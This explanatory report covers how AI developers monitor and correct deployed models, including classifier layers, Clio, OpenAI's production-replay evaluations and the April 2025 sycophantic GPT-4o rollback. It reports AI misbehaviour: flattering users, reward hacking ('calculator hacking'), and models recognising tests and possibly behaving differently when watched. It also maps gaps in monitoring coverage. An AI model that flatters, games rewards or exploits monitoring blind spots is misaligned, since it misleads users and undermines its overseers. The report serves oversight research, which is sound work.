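# Layered internal and external alarms for faulty AI model behaviour after release

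## What an alarm is and how a released model is corrected

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep most of their AI models on servers they control and sell access to the models. People use a model through a chat product or through an API, an interface that lets other firms build the model into their own software. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can keep monitoring a model after release and can change it at any time. Developers often have reason to do so, because released models have flattered users, stated falsehoods and enabled attacks. Such behaviour is a fault if the developer did not intend it, or would not defend it once it knew.

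A signal is evidence of a fault. The developer gathers internal signals itself, by monitoring traffic, running tests on the live service or drawing on its own staff's use of the product. An external signal comes from outside the developer, in a complaint, press report, research paper, regulator's letter or lawsuit. A signal becomes an alarm when it crosses some threshold and a person has to look into it. A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong, and a developer that lowers its threshold to learn of faults sooner will get more false alarms.

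### Why testing before release misses faults

Developers test models before release, some of them at length. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, call such tests valuable but inherently limited. (Their survey is also known as NIST AI 800-4; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, published it in March 2026.)

One limit is that a model may answer the same question differently each time. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the service then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even when engineers set the service to always pick the most likely token, the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes this mainly to server load. Servers process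 requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds up long sums, and because the chip rounds as it goes, the order can change the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the chip works from left to right and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A rounding difference like this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the service picks, and the rest of the answer then differs.

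A model that passes a test once may fail it the next time, and tests easily miss rare faults. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, a test of 1,000 prompts has roughly a one in ten chance of triggering one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), but a service that gives ten million responses a day will produce about a thousand of them daily.

Real use also differs from test sets. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes real tasks as typically more complex and more varied than curated test questions, and AI systems as "jagged", strong and weak in places a human observer would not expect. Users adapt to what the model gives them and find uses that nobody planned for; *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example. Often the developer cannot list the uses. The *International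 AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by international experts, notes that applications in healthcare, finance and education may all use the same model, which makes comprehensive testing in advance very difficult. Rao and colleagues point out that some models can detect that they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

The tested system also keeps changing after release. Developers ship small updates to the model and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. They also move the model to new chips or server software, which can alter the arithmetic described above even when the model itself is unchanged. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, warns that incremental updates carry risk if they skip the checks that the original release went through.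 It also describes a scenario in which the model stays the same but the company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Software agents that used to stall after a few minutes then become useful to a range of users, including political saboteurs.

### What NIST counts as monitoring

Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. These definitions are broad enough that a trial on a small share of users counts as deployment and a weekly test counts as monitoring. For their survey, they drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, and sorted their findings into six categories.

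| Category | Question it answers | Bearing on model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Direct: includes drift, a gradual change or decline in performance |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Indirect: matters when a server problem alters answers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Direct: includes sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of truth |
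| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Direct: includes deceptive behaviour by the model |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Indirect: covers breaches that behaviour may cause |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Indirect: covers effects on society |

The right-hand column is an interpretation of the survey's examples, and the boundaries between categories are not sharp, as the survey acknowledges of its own. For example, a model that starts to flatter people after an update has a human-factors problem and has also drifted. A team that tracks drift only through scores on maths and coding questions would miss this. Human factors may also be the least explored of the six categories, since the subject took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature and came with a wider range of unsolved problems.

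Workshop participants also asked for two things any alarm needs: a baseline of normal performance and a "deviation threshold" that triggers a review. Without the baseline, a developer can't tell whether one week's odd answers are odder than last month's.

### The order in which signals arrive

Signals take different amounts of time to produce, so they arrive in a rough order. The times are estimates, and the order is often different in real incidents.

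1. Staff use (internal). Employees often try a new version before the public does.
2. Traffic monitoring (internal). Automatic checks on live conversations can register a change within minutes or hours, provided that somebody built a check for that kind of fault.
3. User complaints (external). These start within hours on social media and in support queues.
4. Repeated tests on the live service (internal). These lag by as much as the interval between runs, perhaps a day or a week.
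5. Press reports (external). Journalists usually need some days, and often start from the complaints.
6. Research (external). A careful outside measurement takes weeks or months.
7. Regulators' letters (external). These tend to follow the press, by days in a scandal and by months otherwise.
8. Lawsuits (external). These come months or years later, after somebody has suffered harm and found a lawyer.

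Internal signals come earlier than external ones, but only for faults that the developer thought to look for. In the prompts-per-hour scenario from *Deployment Corrections*, the company learns of the misuse from investigative journalists. In another invented case there, automatic monitoring detects a wave of attacks at nearly the same time as users post on Twitter about their success.

Complaints are also biased. Participants in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and the unhappy ones to answer. Other users do not report problems because it is too much trouble or they do not know they can. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model is working well.

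### Five moments and the cost of waiting

An incident has five moments: the fault goes live, the first signal appears (even if people ignore it), the developer accepts that the behaviour is a fault (recognition), a change first reduces the harm (first mitigation), and users stop encountering the fault (full correction).

Time to detect runs from the fault going live to recognition. Time to mitigate runs from recognition to the first mitigation. The first signal falls somewhere inside the time to detect and splits it in two: a stretch when there was no evidence, and a stretch when there was evidence but the developer had not seen it, or had seen it and not believed it. More monitoring shortens only the stretch without evidence. The other one depends on who reads the signals and whether they have the standing to act. (Legal duties to report add clocks of their own, for a "serious incident"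 under the EU AI Act, a harm grave enough that the authorities must hear of it, and for a "critical safety incident", the corresponding term in California's frontier AI law, SB 53.)

Exposure is the number of responses or users affected before the fault is gone. For responses, the formula is

exposure = traffic per day × share affected × days live

The fault described earlier causes one harmful answer in 10,000 on a service with ten million responses a day. If it stays live for six days, it produces 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 6 = 6,000 harmful answers. Suppose the first complaint arrives after one day, and the fault is recognised after five days and completely fixed after six. The four days between complaint and recognition account for 4,000 of the 6,000 harmful answers.

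The formula assumes steady traffic and a constant share. If a first fix only halves the problem, the developer has to calculate each stage separately and add the results. The formula also gives trivial and dangerous errors the same weight, and it does not give the number of people affected, since one person may encounter the fault many times.

A staged release reduces the traffic term. The developer first releases a change to a small share of users, called the canary group, and extends it to more users if nothing goes wrong. With one per cent of the traffic, the same six days produce 60 harmful answers. But there are also fewer complaints to alert the developer. If one harmful answer in a hundred leads to a complaint, the full release yields ten complaints a day and the canary group yields one every ten days. A canary group therefore protects well against faults that are common or that the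 developer measures directly, but it mostly delays the harm from rare faults that only users would notice.

### Means of correction, from fastest to slowest

The quickest repair is usually an edit to the system prompt. Because the prompt is text, a new version can reach every conversation on the developer's own chat product within minutes or hours. An edit can change the model's tone, forbid a topic or remove an instruction that caused the fault, and removing that instruction may fix the fault completely. However, an edit cannot change what the model learned in training, and the model may follow the new instruction only some of the time. The edit also may not reach API customers, who often write their own system prompts.

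Switching off a feature takes a little longer, mainly because someone has to decide whether losing it is justified. *Deployment Corrections* suggests web browsing, the use of other software tools, customers' ability to train the model further on their own data, and long conversations, which a developer can limit by resetting the session after a set number of prompts. This works only when the harm depends on the feature, so it can't correct a fault in ordinary conversation. It also takes the feature away from honest users.

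A rollback returns the live service to an earlier version of the model, prompt or code. Its main advantage is that the developer can remove a fault without understanding it. This requires a working copy of an older version that didn't have the fault. If the older version had a milder form of the fault, the rollback restores that form. A rollback also undoes any improvements the update made.

An output filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads answers before the user does and blocks bad ones, but does not supply good ones in their place. Adjusting an existing filter can be faster than a rollback, but building one for a new kind of fault requires collecting examples, training and testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filtering of requests and answers as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, with the drawbacks of extra computing and some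 vulnerability to attack. Filters suit faults that show in a single answer, such as malicious code. They are poorly suited to flattery, because the fault is in the overall pattern and each sentence may be harmless.

Retraining is the slowest correction, but it can change the model's habits, while a prompt or filter only works around them. The developer trains the model further, often with a changed reward signal, the score that makes some kinds of response more likely. Retraining does not reliably remove abilities, though. *Deployment Corrections* says that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but leaves the underlying capability in place, and the safety report describes methods for making a model "unlearn" something as fragile and prone to side effects. Retraining can also introduce new faults. A model pushed too hard towards human approval may become sycophantic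 or deceptive. The retrained model is a new version, which needs testing and release like any other.

Developers can combine these measures, typically by editing the prompt or rolling back the model to mitigate the fault first, then retraining the model to correct it fully. They can also reduce exposure without fixing the model, by blocking particular users or limiting how many prompts each may send. In the prompts-per-hour scenario, the company restores its old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services.

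The most extreme correction is to withdraw the model. Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Few people depended on either, but withdrawing a model today could break thousands of products built on it. *Deployment Corrections* predicts that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as dependence on them grows.

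### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

All of these measures assume that the developer runs the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model, for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could take down the files it controls, but people could keep using and sharing the copies they already have.

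A corrected version of an open-weight model helps only those who install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a hosted model, where one fix reaches everybody. Filters do not solve the problem either, because a user who holds the weights can run the model without them.

The developer also loses most of its internal signals. It cannot see conversations on other people's machines, so it cannot count faulty answers or estimate exposure. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as checking modified copies that others host publicly and inferring likely misuse from abuse of similar hosted models, but they accept that these do not fully replace the lost signals. Some external signals may improve, because outside researchers can examine an open-weight model far more closely than a hosted one.

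The remaining option is to find faults before releasing the weights. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in steps. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, broader access and an API followed, and the full weights came last. Until it released the weights, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model.

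## How developers watch live traffic

People send AI assistants millions of messages a day, too many for any team to analyse by hand (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Developers therefore leave most of the reading to software, often other AI models, and staff look only at the small share it flags.

### Classifiers that score conversations

A classifier is a program that reads a conversation or a single answer and scores it for one kind of problem, such as sexual content or help with weapons. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers stack classifiers in layers. Fast classifiers screen requests and answers while the user waits. Slower ones that use more computing power then check whatever was flagged. Other programs periodically search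 the stored logs for failures that the fast classifiers can't detect.

Some classifiers are small models trained on labelled examples, while others, usually called graders, are large models given written instructions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote instructions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and had GPT-5 Thinking judge the last answer in each conversation. Instructions are quick to write, so a developer that hears of a new fault could have a grader for it within a day or so and run it over old conversations to find out when the fault began.

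A grader that reads one answer will miss a fault that builds up over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* gives an example from limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. Staff saw failures that pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it began monitoring whole trajectories (the full run of steps in a task), among other changes.

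In late 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic checked the company's safety classifiers on a random sample of 500,000 conversations. They had Claude rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, grouped the conversations by topic, and compared each group's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, harmless programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a group of "unconstrained" role-play conversations on sensitive themes. Because the ratings came from a Claude model, the comparison would not have revealed any errors that the model shared with the classifiers.

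Nearly all of these examples concern what users asked for. A misuse classifier is not designed to detect when a model starts flattering people or inventing facts, so the developer has to build a separate classifier for that.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is bad. A classifier catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which sounds accurate. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the result is this:

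| | Bad | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 |

Only 90 of roughly 10,090 alarms are true, or 0.9%. The general formula is

share of true alarms = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conversations that are bad, c the share of bad ones that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, f decides almost everything. A perfect catch rate would lift the share of true alarms only to 1.0%, while cutting f to 0.01% would lift it to about 8%. The same classifier does very well on a common fault: if one conversation in 100 is bad, about 90% of the alarms are true.

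At two minutes each, 10,090 alarms would keep 42 people busy all day. Watching only the daily count doesn't help much either. If the fault doubled overnight, the count would rise by about 90, to 10,180, and chance alone moves a count of that size by about 100 (its square root) from day to day.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to run a second review of everything the first classifier flags. This review can be slow and expensive per conversation because it handles only one in a thousand. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 45% are true, and one person can read all 181 in about six hours. The daily count can also reveal a doubling of the fault, which would raise it from 181 to 262, while chance moves it by only about 13.

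The two stages together catch 81% of the bad conversations instead of 90%, and the conversations that the first stage misses never reach the second. To learn about those, the developer has to send some unflagged conversations to the second stage as well. The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both mistake monster statistics for threats, the second review removes few of those false alarms. OpenAI's LASER, a tool for a related job, combines logistic classifiers (simple statistical models that need little computing power) with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating.

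Sidhu and colleagues warn that people still have to triage and confirm alerts, and that this burden grows with the volume of alerts. They also cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Repeated tests on the live service

A developer can also send the live service the same set of questions every day or every week and compare the scores. Since the questions never change, a drop in the score points to the model, the system prompt or the servers rather than a change in what users ask. But if the model usually gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, chance can move the score by almost two percentage points either way, so a smaller decline takes several runs to confirm. In their review of company policies, Sidhu and colleagues found that some developers describe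 evaluations after launch to find regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do.

Another way is to apply a fixed grader to fresh samples of real traffic. Williams and colleagues, who do this after each release, found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next. OpenAI also updated system prompts during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. This variation makes an alarm threshold hard to set, because a threshold within the normal range would cause frequent false alarms, while one outside it could miss a change as large as the difference between two models.

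### Evaluations built from past conversations

Ordinary tests use prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they were difficult. OpenAI's production evaluations start from real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model, which the public doesn't have yet, writes the next answer.
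3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Graders count the kinds already on the list. The rate they find is the forecast for the live service.
5. After release, the same graders run on real traffic, and the team compares the result with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the live measurements, although it had updated the method after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

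When a misbehaviour's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where they could be compared with OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before, the replays were right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. The forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one but too rough to predict small changes.

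For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than a much simpler forecast that no rate would change. They were no better on average, largely because many rates had hardly changed. Developers need a warning when a rate changes substantially, which happened in 11 categories, and the replays were more accurate in eight of those.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a good score in training without doing what the trainers wanted). The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the live service produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. At ten million conversations a day, that would be 3,520 cases daily instead of the predicted 170. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not match the live service, for example in how the model's tools behaved. The team estimates that the worst error would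 have been a factor of about 2.5 if the match had been perfect.

Williams and colleagues also report that their audit would have found calculator hacking, a misbehaviour new in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Catching a fault before release reduces the exposure to zero, but very rare faults will still get through. The team set its threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, so the one-in-100,000 fault from the calculation above would fall below it.

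Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. In the study, models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in replays as in live traffic. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found a bias that complicates such measurements. When models judged whether a transcript came from a test, their verdicts depended partly on which company's model had written it. Replacing up to nine of the final messages did not remove the bias. The paper recommends using transcripts from the same family of models as the judge. OpenAI can easily do that with its own traffic, so the problem is probably worse for outsiders.

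Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from it. Sheahan and Carroll argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that governments and independent researchers need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions.

### Clio

Anthropic built Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights, to show patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues explain the steps:

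1. **Summarise.** A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. **Cluster.** Another program turns each summary into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. There can be thousands of groups.
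3. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Label.** A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Clio then sorts the clusters into broader categories.
5. **Audit.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

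For example, one WildChat user asked how to reduce GPU use while training a language model. Clio put this in a cluster about technical guidance on language models, within a very broad category about explaining concepts and solving problems. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Anthropic's own validation figures for Clio date from 2024. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 84% on invented conversations about harmful subjects, and the team believes the lower figure was partly because Claude was evasive about them. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. An automated check of 5,000 real conversations found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5%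 of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. It found a network of accounts this way that were producing keywords to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer, because it knew it could not foresee everything that might go wrong.

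In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the tool. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford, and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They designed their own studies, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. When a run turns up violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

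Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the researchers identified no users but did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) object that the audit considered too weak an adversary. When they tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats, private details could leak despite all its layers of protection.

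According to the appendix, the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to the topic of a conversation, and Anthropic has not validated clusters in which Claude judges how the model behaved. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. It also exaggerates in its labels, and may call ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can grow from one week to the next without any change in the model. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for seeing what those categories contain.

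Clio is better at suggesting what to measure than at measuring it. It also can't find a single extreme case, because it only shows patterns across many conversations. User reports can fill some of that gap. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that these reports identify what people experienced as a problem.

### What developers say they monitor

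Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety and security frameworks of 11 developers and recorded what each describes. In the table below, "vague" means an ambiguous or general commitment that doesn't explain how it would work. User monitoring covers what people do with the model, and output monitoring covers what the model produces. A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report flaws. Escalation covers the ways staff can raise concerns, including whistle-blowing.

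| Developer | User monitoring | Output monitoring | Reporting channels | Bug bounties | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No mention |
| Anthropic | No mention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Vague | No mention | Yes | No mention |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No mention | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Vague | No mention | Yes | No mention |
| Magic | No mention | Vague | No mention | Yes | Vague |
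| Meta | No mention | Vague | No mention | Vague | No mention |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vague |
| NVIDIA | No mention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No mention |
| OpenAI | Yes | Vague | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No mention | Vague | Yes |

Eight of the 11 clearly describe bug bounties. Only six clearly describe output monitoring, which a developer needs to notice a fault in the model itself, and only four clearly describe a way for staff to escalate concerns.

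The table covers published policies and, according to the survey, doesn't show everything the companies do. Anthropic has no entry for user monitoring, yet it published a long paper on how it analyses users' conversations. OpenAI's researchers run 20 graders over live traffic, but the table marks the company's output monitoring as vague. A "yes" also doesn't show that the monitoring works or that anybody acts on it. Some of the coding is debatable too. For example, the table marks xAI's bug bounties as vague, although the survey's summary says that the company's disclosure programme includes them.

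### Privacy and traffic that the developer cannot see

Detailed logs help developers trace what went wrong, but they also record people's private lives. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that their principles conflict here, because collecting less data protects users but can leave too little to reconstruct an incident. In 2025, privacy rules slowed Anthropic's engineers as they searched for the cause of Claude's degraded answers.

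Raising Clio's minimum cluster size protects users' privacy better but hides faults that affect more conversations. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a fault that affects one in 10,000 appears about 25 times. If the minimum were 50 conversations, Clio would drop the fault even if it sorted all 25 into the same cluster. Anthropic also acknowledges that errors in its research runs are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster. Its safety runs avoid both problems by giving up some of the privacy protection.

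These measurements exclude much of the traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' use, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding product Codex and every conversation with an attached file. Anthropic's 2026 pilot also excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers. A fault that mostly affects businesses, or that only appears when someone uploads a document, could therefore persist for a long time without changing any of these figures.

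Some organisations have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their conversations. Anthropic leaves these accounts out of Clio even in safety runs. A fast classifier could in principle still check each answer as it passes through, but the developer cannot review, replay or cluster the conversations afterwards. It has to rely on its own tests of the live service and on customer complaints.

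Where customers run a model on their own machines, the developer can't check its answers as they are produced. Developers can also miss part of what happens with hosted models because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the signs of an incident may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the firms that build products on the model. Some developers give customers tools to do their own monitoring, such as Azure AI Foundry Observability, which Microsoft released in May 2025 and which lets customers monitor their AI applications continuously. The customer then gets the alert, and the model's developer learns of the fault only if the customer reports it. NVIDIA's framework describes watermarks in its models' output that let scanning tools trace a bad text or image back to its source, but only after someone has noticed that it is bad.

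## The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had withdrawn it by 29 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives dates for most of the steps and describes the checks that failed to stop the update. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

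### Five days in April

| Date | Event | Time since rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Some expert testers say the model feels slightly off | – |
| Thursday 24 April | Rollout begins | 0 |
| Friday 25 April | Rollout is complete | about 1 day |
| By Saturday 26 April | Users complain in public | 1 to 2 days |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the fault | about 3 days |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI edits the system prompt | just over 3 days |
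| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts the rollback | about 4 days |
| Tuesday 29 April | Rollback is complete | about 5 days |

Detection took about three days, or two counting from when everyone had the update. Mitigation took a matter of hours. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), all users had the older version by late Tuesday.

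OpenAI's posts give no count of flattering responses. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly users, which is an upper limit on the number of people affected. The dates allow a rough estimate of when the exposure happened, assuming that traffic shifted steadily during the rollout and the rollback, and that each step happened at noon except the prompt edit, which happened at midnight. On these assumptions, the update handled the equivalent of four full days of traffic, three of them before the prompt edit. Even if the edit had worked perfectly, it would have prevented only a quarter of the exposure.

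The April update was probably not the whole fault, although the account above treats it that way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, identifies the version OpenAI restored as a late March update that staff called GG. It was one of the updates Altman meant. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding.

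The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but restored a milder form of it. Detection took about a month, measured from GG's release. OpenAI then adjusted the system prompt of the version it kept. On 7 August, 100 days after the rollback, GPT-5, a less flattering model, replaced GPT-4o as the default.

### What each check found

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tried those on some users. The one that did best, known internally as HH, became the update, which went through four kinds of check.

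**Offline evaluations** run a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI's evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of the tests used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process.

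**Safety evaluations** could block a launch. They mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Neither category includes empty praise for a user's business plan. OpenAI doesn't report separate safety results for this update, but it normally runs these checks before trying a model on users, so HH presumably passed. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to block launches. It also checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and hires testers to attack its models, but mainly does so for its most advanced ones. It doesn't say whether HH went through either check.

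**A/B tests** give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of people on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Users liked the new model, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

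**"Vibe checks"** are long, informal conversations between the model and experienced staff, who judge whether it behaves as it should. They were the only checks that produced a warning, with some testers saying the model felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In the New York Times account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too prone to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been talking about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

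### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

OpenAI says it weighed positive evaluations and A/B results against the subjective impressions of some testers. It launched the update because users had responded well. The testers had no score to compare with those results, and no rule allowed a problem with the model's personality to stop a launch. Commercial pressure may also have influenced the decision. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company, and HH did well on it.

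The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers may often feel that a new version is slightly off because it is new, and a company that stopped every launch for that reason would release very little. OpenAI does not say how many earlier misgivings had turned out to be false alarms. Willison nevertheless says OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

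The evidence also conflicted less than it seemed to. A good maths score says nothing about flattery, and approval from users is what one would expect from a flattering model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had started with a 20% suspicion that the update was badly sycophantic. Suppose also that A/B users approve of 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of sound ones. Their approval should then have raised the suspicion to 27%:

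0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

If testers complain of an odd feel in 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, and testers and users err independently, the testers' complaint raises the probability of sycophancy again, to 53%. On these numbers, OpenAI launched an update that was probably sycophantic, with no result that counted against it.

Before deciding, OpenAI could also have checked the testers' impression by using a grader to count flattering replies from the old and new versions in the A/B test. That would probably have taken a few days, about as long as the update stayed live.

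### User approval as both target and alarm

Users liked the update because of how OpenAI trained it. In a training stage called reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, so the new signal rewarded some answers just for agreeing with the user. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

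OpenAI then used the same kind of evidence to decide whether the result was good. Thumbs ratings were among the A/B measures, and the others, side-by-side preferences and usage, also tend to rise when a model pleases people. To a first approximation,

change in approval = effect of better answers + effect of more flattery

One update might gain three points of approval because its answers are better. Another might lose one point because its answers are worse but gain four from flattery, for the same net rise of three. Training can produce either update, and an alarm that responds only to falling approval would not go off for either.

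Choosing among candidates made this worse. If several versions are about equally useful but differ in how much they flatter, the one with the highest approval tends to be the most flattering. OpenAI therefore used approval to train the model, to help choose HH over the other candidates, and to justify launching it. Testing the update on more users, or for longer, would have measured approval more precisely without revealing what caused it.

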